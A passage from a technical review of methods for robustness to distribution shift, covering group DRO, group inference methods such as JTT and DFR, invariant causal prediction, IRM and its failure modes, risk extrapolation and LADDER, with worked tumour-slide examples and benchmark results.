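2. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp\big(\eta_q\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size, then rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Change the model's parameters $\theta$ by $-\eta_\theta\,q_g\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$, an ordinary gradient step multiplied by the group's weight.

Groups with high losses gain weight, so the model learns more from their examples. With hospitals as groups, a model that relies on colour makes twice as many mistakes at the second hospital as at the first, so the second hospital's weight rises towards 1. But colour is still the better cue even at that hospital. With the colour grouping, shape already has a lower weighted error than colour at the equal starting weights (0.25 compared with 0.50). A model that relies on shape has the same average loss in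 both groups, so neither group's weight tends to grow.

Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier version of group DRO, which trained only on the group with the highest loss at each step, was unstable. They prove that if the group weights change gradually and the loss is convex, the error of the averaged solution after $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the proof doesn't cover the models they trained. The extra computation added less than 5% to the running time.

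### Waterbirds

Their best-known test uses Waterbirds, a data set they made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Each combination of bird and background is a group, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. The researchers also used CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the smallest group is blond men.

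With ordinary training, ERM was 97.3% accurate on average on Waterbirds but 60.0% accurate on the worst group. Group DRO helped reliably only once the researchers stopped the network from fitting the training data perfectly. The worst-group test accuracies were:

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
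| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Under standard training, the networks classified nearly every training image correctly, even in the smallest groups. When every group's loss is near zero, group DRO has no group to emphasise, and a model that minimises the average loss also minimises the worst-group loss. The networks failed because what they had learned about the rare groups didn't generalise to new images. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO doesn't help in this regime, although it was 16.9 points ahead of ERM on Waterbirds.

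A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the network from fitting every training image. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM did poorly on the smallest groups, and its worst-group accuracy was 35.7% even on the training data, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Small groups still generalised less well under group DRO, so the researchers added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, choosing $C$ by validation. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

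A simpler alternative is to give each group the same fixed total weight. After tuning, this scored 88.0% on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ERM. In MultiNLI, a model has to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words are the misleading cue. Equal weighting scored 64.8% on the worst group there, below both ERM (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%). Equal weights don't adjust for some groups being harder to fit than others. Zhai warns that heuristics such as reweighting examples usually don't work as expected under distribution shift.

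ERM prefers colour in the two-cue example because shape is noisy, but in Waterbirds the bird itself determines the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, show that linear classifiers can rely on a spurious feature even when another feature predicts the label perfectly and is easy to learn. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits with an added background value, and reversed the background at test time. Test accuracy fell steadily as they strengthened the link between background and label in training. They trace the effect to imbalances that the link creates in the data, and prove that in their simple tasks the effect disappears without those imbalances.

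### Choosing the wrong groups

Developers often group people by whichever attribute shows a gap in accuracy. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex than for the other. Rebalancing the data by sex did not help. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that these were not equally common in men and women. When researchers balanced the test data for drains and wires, the gap disappeared.

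Alloula and colleagues reproduced this situation in four data sets of digits, X-rays, faces and comments. In the training data, a spurious attribute matched the label in 95% of one subgroup and 80% of the other, so the subgroups resemble the two source hospitals. In the test data, it matched the label half the time. The researchers trained models with group DRO and with resampling (which draws equally from every group), and changed only the grouping. Accuracy on the worse subgroup was 70.5% with ERM. Averaged over group DRO and resampling, it was 69.4% when they grouped by subgroup and 77.9% when they grouped by label and spurious attribute. Grouping by the spurious attribute, which caused the gap between the subgroups, therefore did more to close it than grouping by the subgroups themselves.

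Their explanation is that reweighting helps if it can make the training data resemble the test data. Whatever weights the two subgroups are given, the spurious attribute still matches the label at least 80% of the time. Across the groupings, the closest match that reweighting could achieve correlated strongly with test performance (coefficients of 0.73 to 0.97). The researchers could calculate this match only because they had designed the test distribution.

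But the groups don't have to be exact. When Alloula and colleagues assigned some examples to the wrong group, performance fell noticeably only when more than 10% were misassigned, and both methods still beat ERM. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, making 64 groups. Group DRO still scored 78.9% on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the exact groups and 37.8% for ERM.

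### The cost of learning many distributions

Theorists study the same objective under the name multi-distribution learning. A learner can draw labelled examples from each of $k$ distributions and must find a predictor whose highest risk across these distributions is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable. The number of examples needed depends on how flexible the class of predictors is.

The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension $d$ (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the predictors in the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a line that return 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it can give a single point either label, but they can't give 0 to the lower of two points and 1 to the higher, so their VC dimension is 1. The sixteen rules that use shape and colour have a VC dimension of 4, because they can label the four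 combinations of cues in every possible way.

Learning one distribution takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) points out that drawing equally many examples from each of $k$ distributions multiplies the cost by about $k$. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*, posed the true cost as an open problem. The best lower bound was of order $(d+k\ln k)/\varepsilon^2$, and the known algorithms needed more. Later that year, Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, largely closed the gap. Apart from slowly growing factors, the cost is

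$$\frac{d+k}{\varepsilon^2}$$

For $k=50$ hospitals and a class with $d=1{,}000$, the sum $d+k$ is 1,050, while the product $dk$ is 50,000. A learner can achieve this saving by training one predictor for all the distributions and drawing more examples from those where the predictor does badly. Checking a single predictor's error on one distribution takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, however flexible the class is, which roughly explains why $k$ appears as a separate term.

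Peng lists group DRO among the applications, along with fairness between groups of people, for which the paper cites work by Mohri and others from 2019. In every application, the guarantee covers the $k$ distributions and their mixtures and nothing else. (For unseen domains, which a later section covers, the cost can grow with $k\times d$ instead.)

### Training without group labels

Group labels are expensive, and developers may not know which cue is spurious. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) say that annotating possible spurious features is impractical for the web-scale data used to train large vision-language models. Several methods therefore infer the groups from a first model's mistakes. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a model by ERM, then trains a second model with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong.

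JTT can work perfectly in the two-cue example. The first model follows colour, so its mistakes are exactly the images whose colour misleads. The second model then depends on how much extra weight they get:

| Weight on each mistake | Best rule | Average accuracy on the sources | Worst-group accuracy, grouped by colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.9 | Follow colour | 85% | 0% |
| 1.9 to 17 | Follow shape | 75% | 75% |
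| Above 17 | Predict the opposite of colour | 15% | 0% |

A developer who chooses the weight by average accuracy on fresh source images will choose one below 1.9 and end up with ERM's rule. Finding the useful range requires validation images with group labels. JTT also assumes that the first model has learned the spurious cue. If it had learned shape instead, it would misclassify the images whose shape suggests the wrong label, and giving those images extra weight would favour colour.

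Deep feature reweighting (DFR) assumes that an ERM network has learned both the intended and the spurious cue, but that its last layer relies too much on the spurious one. DFR keeps the rest of the network fixed and retrains the last layer on a small held-out set with the same number of examples from each group. If half the images in that set have a misleading colour, colour predicts the label correctly only 50% of the time, compared with 75% for shape, so the new last layer should favour shape.

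Some researchers had found that retraining the last layer helps even without balanced groups. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both stages of training. Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the original training set. They argue that apparent exceptions balance the groups indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), for example, weights each held-out example in proportion to $e^{-\gamma\hat p}$, where $\hat p$ is the first model's probability for the correct label. Like JTT, it gives more weight to examples that the first model predicts poorly.

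Another approach compares two data sets that contain the groups in different proportions. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes one such method, GIC, which looks for an attribute whose relation to the label differs between the data sets. With the two source hospitals, that attribute would be colour, since shape has the same relation to the label in both.

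### Recent comparisons

*SAGE* (2026) compares worst-group accuracies according to which group labels each method uses:

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| DFR | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| CnC | Validation | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| LfF | Validation | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| DISC | None | 88.7% | – |

Like JTT, CnC (Correct-n-Contrast) and LfF (Learning from Failure) use the errors of a first or auxiliary model. On these two benchmarks, labelling the groups in the whole training set has little or no advantage over labelling them only in the validation set. DFR also uses its validation labels to retrain the last layer.

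Methods that train without group labels often need them to choose settings. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) therefore classifies JTT and CnC as supervised by validation groups. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy to choose the final version of every model in its comparison, including those trained without group labels. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models on 12 data sets for *Change is Hard* (2023) and found that choosing by accuracy on the worst class, which needs no group labels, was surprisingly effective. This can't help in the two-cue example, because each rule is equally accurate on both labels, so "follow colour" would be chosen with a worst-class accuracy of 85%, against 75% for the other rule.

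The ERM baseline also varies between papers. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) compares two ERM baselines, and the stronger one has higher worst-group accuracy on seven of nine data sets, in one case 75.6% compared with 41.7%. Some of the gains reported for new methods may therefore come from better ordinary training.

Results are worse when a group is tiny or missing. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) includes a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird is on its usual background. Group DRO over the four combinations of bird type and background is then impossible, because two have no training examples. Worst-group accuracy fell from 64.9% on the ordinary version to 46.4% for ERM, and from 79.1% to 61.5% for LfF.

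In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tried several methods with only 800 training and 200 validation images. One data set used Camelyon17 tumour slides, selected so that a colour cast matched the label 98% of the time. Each of the two minority groups had eight training images and two validation images. Worst-group accuracy was 9.2% for ERM, 23.0% for DFR and 53.9% for group DRO. DFR was probably at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images. Group DRO started from the biased ERM network instead of training from scratch.

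If a group has only two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so choosing between models is partly luck. On one set of face photographs, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.8% with the true group labels and 40.8% with less accurate labels from an automatic tool. Delzer and Bender blame the validation set for such reversals. The method that did best most often, which Bender had helped to develop, needs no group labels. It generates altered images and uses a teacher to label them. In these experiments the teacher was a model free of the spurious correlation, and the other methods didn't have access to such a model.

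## Features and predictors that stay the same across domains

In the two-cue example, Group DRO selects shape only if the developers record the colour of every training image. The methods in this section require only a record of which hospital each slide came from. Shape is equally reliable at both source hospitals, but the reliability of colour differs between them, and developers can treat that difference as a warning about colour. They then assume that whatever is stable across the source domains will stay stable in the target domain, though everything else may change a great deal.

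Researchers have meant at least three things by "stable". Write $\Phi(X)$ for features that a model computes from an input. The features themselves may have the same distribution in every domain, or they may have the same distribution given the label, or the label may have the same distribution given the features. The source hospitals give these results:

| Features kept | $P(\Phi(X))$ | $P(\Phi(X)\mid Y)$ | $P(Y\mid\Phi(X))$ |
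|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Same | Same | Same |
| Colour | Same | Different | Different |
| Both cues | Different | Different | Different |

Colour indicates each label on half the slides at both hospitals, so its distribution is the same at both. The joint distribution of the two cues differs because they agree on 70% of slides at the first hospital and 65% at the second.

### Matching the distribution of features

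Many methods are designed to make $P(\Phi(X))$ the same in every domain. In a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), one network computes features, and a second is trained to predict from them which domain an input came from. The first is trained to produce features that predict the label but make the second network fail. CORAL instead penalises differences between the domains' feature covariances, and methods based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalise differences in the averages of a large family of functions of the features. In domain adaptation, developers use these methods to match the source to the unlabelled target. In domain generalisation, they match the source domains to one another and hope that the target will match too.

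The Ben-David bound motivates feature matching, which makes the source error and the divergence small but ignores the joint error $\lambda$. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which ignoring $\lambda$ makes the method fail. Source inputs lie evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5. Target inputs lie evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. A rule that returns 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is perfect on both domains. Now let the feature be $x+1$ for source inputs and $x-1$ for target inputs. Both domains then cover the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so the match is perfect, but the source has label 1 above 0.5 and the target has it below 0.5. Any prediction from this feature is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so a predictor's two error rates sum to 1, and lowering one raises the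 other.

In that example half the inputs have each label in both domains. If the label proportions differ, even a feature map that keeps the labels consistent can't avoid errors. Suppose 50% of slides show a tumour at one hospital and 20% at another, and the features have the same distribution at both. Any predictor that uses those features reports tumours equally often at the two hospitals. A reported rate that is close to 50% is far from 20%, and each percentage point of discrepancy requires at least one point of error. Therefore

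$$R_1(f)+R_2(f)\ge|0.50-0.20|=0.30$$

Zhao and colleagues prove a general bound of this type. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) restates it for the case where the features match perfectly and the source error is zero. The target error is then at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart the two label distributions are. For 50% and 20% this gives less than 0.04, so with two labels the direct count gives a much stronger bound. Either version also applies between two source domains. A developer who perfectly matches the features of two hospitals with different tumour rates therefore loses accuracy in training, before any new hospital is involved.

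Matching $P(\Phi(X)\mid Y)$ avoids this problem because it compares tumours with tumours and healthy tissue with healthy tissue. It would also reject colour in the two-cue example. But it fails if the mix of cases within a class changes, for example when one hospital has a higher proportion of advanced tumours. The remaining methods in this section mostly concern how the label relates to the features.

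### Invariant causal prediction

Causal models give a reason to expect some relations to be stable. A structural equation model writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise, so the label satisfies

$$Y=f_Y(\text{direct causes of }Y,\;N_Y)$$

An intervention replaces one or more equations in the model. If the domains differ only by interventions on variables other than the label, the label has the same equation and noise distribution in every domain. The distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes is then the same in every domain, including unseen ones.

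*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses this fact in reverse to find the causes. Its method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), fits a regression on every subset of the inputs, tests whether the prediction errors have the same distribution in all domains, and keeps the subsets that pass. If the test wrongly rejects the set of direct causes at most 5% of the time, then with a probability of at least 95% that set is kept, and every input common to all the kept subsets is a direct cause. This guarantee holds even when the domains hardly differ, but many subsets then pass and may have no input in common, in which case the method identifies no causes.

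Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the link to prediction with three variables. $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1=N_1,\qquad Y=X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2=Y+N_2$$

The noise terms $N_1$ and $N_Y$ both have variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in the first source domain and 20 in the second, and $N_2$ has variance 1. Least squares gives these coefficients:

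| Inputs used | First domain | Second domain |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on the cause has the same coefficient in both domains. If an intervention in a third domain fixes $X_2$ at one million, a rule that uses both inputs is wrong by about 900,000, while the rule $\hat Y=X_1$ is no worse than before. ERM would not learn $\hat Y=X_1$ from any mixture of the two source domains, because $X_2$ is a very good predictor in both. Minimising the higher of the two training risks doesn't produce it either, because the solution also minimises some weighted average of those risks.

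ICP would reject the right predictor here, $\hat Y=X_1$, because its errors have different distributions in the two domains, with variance 10 in one and 20 in the other. This change in noise is an intervention on the label's equation, which ICP's guarantee excludes. The number of subsets to test also doubles with each added input, so twenty inputs give about a million. With images, the inputs are pixels, which don't cause one another or the label in any useful sense.

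The causal argument also fits the tumour example less well than it may seem, because a tumour changes the shape of the cells, which makes shape an effect of the label. Shape's relation to the label is stable only because both labels are equally common at every hospital. If 10% of slides at a new hospital showed a tumour, the chance of a tumour when shape indicates one would fall from 75% to 25%. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss this problem in a dialogue between two fictional students. One says that most image labels record what a person decided after looking at the picture, so the image causes the label. The other replies that an X-ray's label could come from a biopsy, which the image did not cause.

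### Anchor regression

ICP protects against interventions of any size, and a predictor that prepares for all of them may give up a lot of accuracy to guard against changes that never happen. *Anchor regression* (2018) lets the developer choose a limit. It applies to linear models and uses an anchor $A$, a variable such as the domain label that shifts the other variables but isn't affected by them. Let $r=Y-b^\top X$ be the prediction error for coefficients $b$, with all variables centred, and let $\bar r_A$ be the part of that error that a linear function of the anchor can predict. Anchor regression solves

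$$\min_b\;\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\bar r_A)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar r_A^{\,2}\big]$$

If the anchor is the domain label, $\bar r_A$ is the average error in each domain. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ adds a penalty on rules that predict too high in some domains and too low in others.

The penalty $\gamma$ can be read as a size of shift. In a linear model, moving a domain's averages twice as far from the overall average doubles $\bar r_A$ and multiplies its square by four. The objective is therefore the squared error if every domain's shift were $\sqrt\gamma$ times as large. It is also the worst-case squared error over shifts up to that size in the directions that occur in training. Suppose two hospitals of equal size have average stain intensities of 4 and 6. With $\gamma=9$, the guarantee covers hospitals with averages from 2 to 8, if the other variables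 shift in proportion.

In the two-cue example, anchor regression gives the same result as least squares. If we code each cue and the label as +1 or −1, all of them average zero at every hospital. Every linear rule without a constant term then has an average error of zero in each domain, so the penalty is zero for any $\gamma$. Least squares gives shape a coefficient of 0.29 and colour 0.60, so the sign of the prediction always follows colour. The third hospital differs in how colour relates to the label, but anchor regression's allowed set contains only changes in averages.

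### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that would work on raw images and learn the features itself. They say that features $\Phi$ elicit an invariant predictor if a single classifier $w$ on top of them is optimal in every domain at once. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for the most accurate such predictor on the source domains:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\text{ for every source domain }e$$

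The accuracy term is necessary because constant features also satisfy the constraint, at least when the label proportions are the same everywhere.

Whether colour satisfies the constraint depends on the loss. Under log loss, the best classifier outputs the true probability of each label. Given colour alone, the label it indicates has probability 0.9 at the first hospital and 0.8 at the second, so no single classifier is optimal at both and colour violates the constraint. Shape satisfies it because the corresponding probability is 0.75 at both. Under 0–1 loss, the best classifier only has to predict the more likely label. Following colour does this at both hospitals, so colour satisfies the constraint too. Following colour remains optimal when the features include both cues, so IRM with 0–1 loss would return the same rule as ERM.

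The difference matters because a spurious cue often changes in strength before it changes in direction. Log loss and squared loss detect the drop from 0.9 to 0.8, while 0–1 loss would detect a change only once colour matched the label less than half the time. For log loss and squared loss with two labels, the IRM constraint is equivalent to requiring that each feature value have the same expected label in every domain where it occurs. The constraint doesn't require the noise to be the same across domains, so unlike ICP, IRM accepts $\hat Y=X_1$ in the three-variable example.

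Each constraint in IRM contains an optimisation problem of its own, which makes the method impractical for neural networks. The usable version, IRMv1, treats the whole network $\Phi$ as the predictor, multiplies its output by a dummy number $w$, and checks whether changing $w$ from 1 would reduce the risk in any domain:

$$\min_\Phi\sum_e\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

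A network that relies on colour and is tuned to the pooled rate of 85% is underconfident at the first hospital and overconfident at the second. Scaling its output up would reduce the loss at the first, and scaling it down would reduce the loss at the second, so both gradients are non-zero. A network that uses only shape can have a gradient of zero at both hospitals.

This signal is weak when the source domains are similar. In the two-cue example, with half the squared error as the loss, the best shape-only predictor has a total source risk of 0.75, compared with 0.44 for the ERM solution. The squared gradients of the ERM solution sum to only 0.0036, so the IRMv1 objective is lower for the shape-only predictor only if $\lambda$ is above about 87.

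### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST. They gave each handwritten digit a label of 0 if it was between 0 and 4 and a label of 1 otherwise, then reversed 25% of the labels at random. They coloured the digits so that colour matched the label as often as it does in the two-cue example, which takes its numbers from this data set. Accuracies over ten runs were:

| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
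|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using only the digit | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 came within about six percentage points of the accuracy of a network trained without colour information. It did this using two training domains in which colour was the stronger predictor of the label. Neither ERM nor group DRO over the domains could do the same.

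The comparison favoured IRMv1, however. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues used the test domain to choose IRMv1's settings but chose ERM's arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random settings and squared loss, IRMv1 still generally had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But the IRMv1 network that best met its training objective did worse on the test domain than a predictor that always returns zero, so someone without test data would have had no evident way to pick a good network. On larger benchmarks, covered in a later section, IRM has not consistently beaten ERM.

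### How many domains IRM needs

Colour is a single spurious cue, and two domains are enough to expose it. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training domains extends to all domains when the data are linear combinations of stable and unstable variables, the training domains are diverse enough, and there are roughly $d-r+d/r$ of them. Here $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the number of independent features the model keeps. With 100 inputs and 50 features, the formula gives 52 domains.

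*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives a sharper result for classification on how many source domains IRM requires. It assumes that each example's label is drawn first, followed by some stable features, whose relation to the label is fixed, and $d_e$ others, whose averages vary across domains. All the features are normally distributed, and the classifier's input is a transformation of them. When the transformation is linear, the solution to IRM is the best predictor that uses only the stable features if and only if there are more than $d_e$ source domains.

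The reason is that changes in spurious features can cancel out. Suppose a scanner records a red and a blue reading, each with variance 1. At the first hospital, a tumour raises the average red reading by 1 and the blue by 0.5, and healthy tissue lowers them by the same amounts. At the second hospital, the shifts are 0.5 for red and 1 for blue. Neither reading has a stable relation to the label, but their sum shifts by 1.5 at both hospitals, so it passes the invariance test. IRM includes the sum because adding it to the stable features makes the predictor more accurate on the sources. The sum is then misleading at a new hospital where both readings shift in the opposite direction. A third source hospital where each reading shifted by 1 would have prevented this, because no combination of the two readings shifts equally at all three. Real images may vary in dozens of such ways, and few data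 sets have dozens of suitably different domains.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor can satisfy the IRM constraint while using only spurious features. If those features are predictive enough in the source domains, this predictor has a lower error rate on those domains than the best invariant predictor.

For non-linear features, more training domains may not help. One construction surrounds the typical spurious features of each training domain with a ball large enough to hold nearly all of that domain's examples. The predictor uses only the stable features inside these balls, but outside them it uses all features, exactly as ERM would. With 500 spurious dimensions and a moderate radius, fewer than two training examples in ten million fall outside, so the IRMv1 penalty is almost zero. But nearly all examples from a sufficiently different test domain fall outside, so the predictor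 treats them as ERM would. If the spurious relations have also reversed strongly enough, its error rate there can exceed 97%.

This proves that IRMv1's objective can't rule out such a predictor, but training may not find it. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction relies on training domains that barely overlap, so that features can in effect encode an example's domain. They cite Ahuja and others, who argue that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only when the domains overlap substantially. In the two-cue example, all four combinations of shape and colour occur at every hospital, so there is no unseen region where a predictor could behave differently.

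### Predictors that IRMv1 wrongly accepts

Kamath and colleagues studied this kind of two-cue problem and found a gap between IRM and IRMv1. IRM requires the classifier to be the best of all functions of the features. IRMv1 requires only that rescaling the classifier's output would not improve it, which is a weaker condition.

To see what gets through, code the cues and the label as +1 or −1 and use squared loss. Let $a$ be the average product of shape and label and $b_e$ the average product of colour and label in domain $e$. For a predictor $w_1\cdot\text{shape}+w_2\cdot\text{colour}$, the gradient is zero when

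$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2w_1w_2\,a\,b_e=w_1a+w_2b_e$$

If this holds for two different values of $b_e$, subtracting one equation from the other gives $2w_1w_2a=w_2$. One possibility is $w_2=0$, which leaves the shape predictor $w_1=a$ and the trivial predictor $w_1=0$. The other is

$$w_1=\frac{1}{2a},\qquad w_2=\pm\sqrt{\frac12-\frac{1}{4a^2}}$$

These extra solutions use colour, but they pass the test in every domain. They exist only if $a^2>\tfrac12$, meaning shape is wrong less than 14.6% of the time. In the two-cue example $a=0.5$, so there are none, and IRMv1 correctly selects shape given a large enough penalty and unlimited data. Under log loss, the extra solutions appear when shape is wrong less than 7.7% of the time.

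Their main counterexample has shape wrong 10% of the time, and colour wrong 20% and 25% of the time in the sources and 90% in the target. The figures are half the mean squared error, and the third row is the limit of IRMv1 as $\lambda$ grows:

| Predictor | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 in the limit | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
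| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, although shape is the better cue even in the source domains. Adding more source domains in which colour is wrong less than 28% of the time doesn't change which predictor it selects. This harms only the confidence of the predictions, because the first three predictors all take their sign from shape and so have an error rate of 10% in every domain. In experiments with neural networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM and performed about as well.

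Sampling error can also make the strict version of IRM fail. Kamath and colleagues took three domains from which IRM learns the right rule and changed the match rates by half a percentage point or less, as could happen in a finite sample. After the change, no useful predictor was exactly invariant, and strict IRM returned the trivial predictor. A moderate $\lambda$ allows for such noise, but nobody knows a principled way to choose it.

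Even the ideal form of IRM can select a poor predictor when several are invariant. In one example, one invariant predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every domain, and another has a loss of $0.47+0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between domains from about −0.17 to 0.33. If $\theta$ is negative in all the source domains, IRM selects the second predictor, whose loss approaches 0.50 in the worst domain.

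Invariance across the source domains does not guarantee invariance elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues describe a continuous family of domains in which only the reliability of colour changes in the first part, and only the reliability of shape changes in the rest. Even infinitely many training domains from the first part would not reveal the change in the second. They prove that almost any two domains are enough to ensure invariance across the whole family if the inputs and labels take finitely many values and the domain probabilities vary analytically, which rules out such abrupt changes. That is a strong assumption about hospitals, and a pathologist could hardly judge whether it holds.

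### Risk extrapolation

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) replaces the test on classifiers with a comparison of risks. Unlike group DRO, it allows negative weights on the source domains' risks. In the notation of *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022), it minimises

$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e\lambda_e=1\\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}}\;\sum_e\lambda_e R_e(f)$$

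With two domains and $\lambda_{\min}=-k$, the maximum is the higher risk plus $k$ times the gap between the two risks. If the risk rises from one domain to the other, the method allows for a further rise in the same direction.

"Follow colour" has source risks of 0.10 and 0.20, so its extrapolated risk is $0.20+0.10k$. "Follow shape" has a risk of 0.25 for every $k$. Setting $k=0$ gives group DRO, which selects colour, but shape has the lower extrapolated risk for any $k$ above 0.5. The extrapolation is exact here. Each unit increase in $k$ corresponds to a hospital where colour matches the label 10 percentage points less often, and at $k=7$ the formula gives 0.90, the true risk at the third hospital. $k$ sets the size of the allowed set, much as $\gamma$ does in anchor regression, but this set also includes changes in correlation. The extrapolation also works with 0–1 loss, which IRM can't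 use.

In practice the method usually minimises the sum of the risks plus a multiple of their variance, which is easier to optimise. This version is the VREx method from the OoD-Bench comparison.

A predictor can rely on a stable relation and still have unequal risk across domains, because some domains may be noisier than others. In the three-variable example, the causal rule $\hat Y=X_1$ has squared errors of 10 and 20 in the two sources, while the rule $\hat Y=X_2$ has an error of 1 in both. Risk extrapolation therefore selects the spurious rule however heavily it penalises differences in risk, whereas IRM rules it out. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to the variance penalty, so that penalty doesn't solve the problem of having too few domains.

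### Adapting the predictor instead

All these methods look for one rule that suits every domain. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chaos Is a LADDER* that no single rule may work well, because the relation between an image's relevant content and its label can vary between domains (concept shift). Their method, LADDER, uses a domain's overall look to choose which source domains' rules to rely on.

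The method trains two encoders, one for content that predicts the label and one for style that identifies the domain. It then freezes both and fits a separate classifier on the content features of each source domain. For a new domain, it measures the Wasserstein distance $d_e$ between the styles of a set of unlabelled inputs and those of each source domain $e$. The $K$ nearest sources get weights proportional to $e^{-d_e/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights fall with distance, and the prediction is the weighted average of their classifiers' scores. As in the original blood-cell method, the trained model's parameters do not change.

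LADDER replaces invariance with smoothness, the assumption that domains with similar styles have similar prediction rules. Under this and several technical conditions, Jiang and colleagues bound the error in the target rule by a sum of three kinds of term. The first reflects how hard it is to fit each source classifier, and the second how hard it is to estimate the style distributions. The third depends on how close the nearest sources are, and is of order $(K/E)^{1/m}$ for $E$ source domains whose styles vary in $m$ dimensions. If $m=5$ and $K$ stays fixed, halving this term requires 32 times as many domains. The method is therefore better suited to problems with many domains, such as images from hundreds of wildlife cameras, than to problems with few, such as data from two hospitals.

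Jiang and colleagues report higher overall and group-averaged accuracy for LADDER in simulations, on satellite images (FMoW) and on wildlife photographs grouped by camera location (iWildCam). LADDER has an advantage over ERM and IRM in such comparisons because it uses unlabelled inputs from the target domain before predicting. Those inputs are easy to collect in a monitoring project with many cameras, but not in a clinic diagnosing its first patient.

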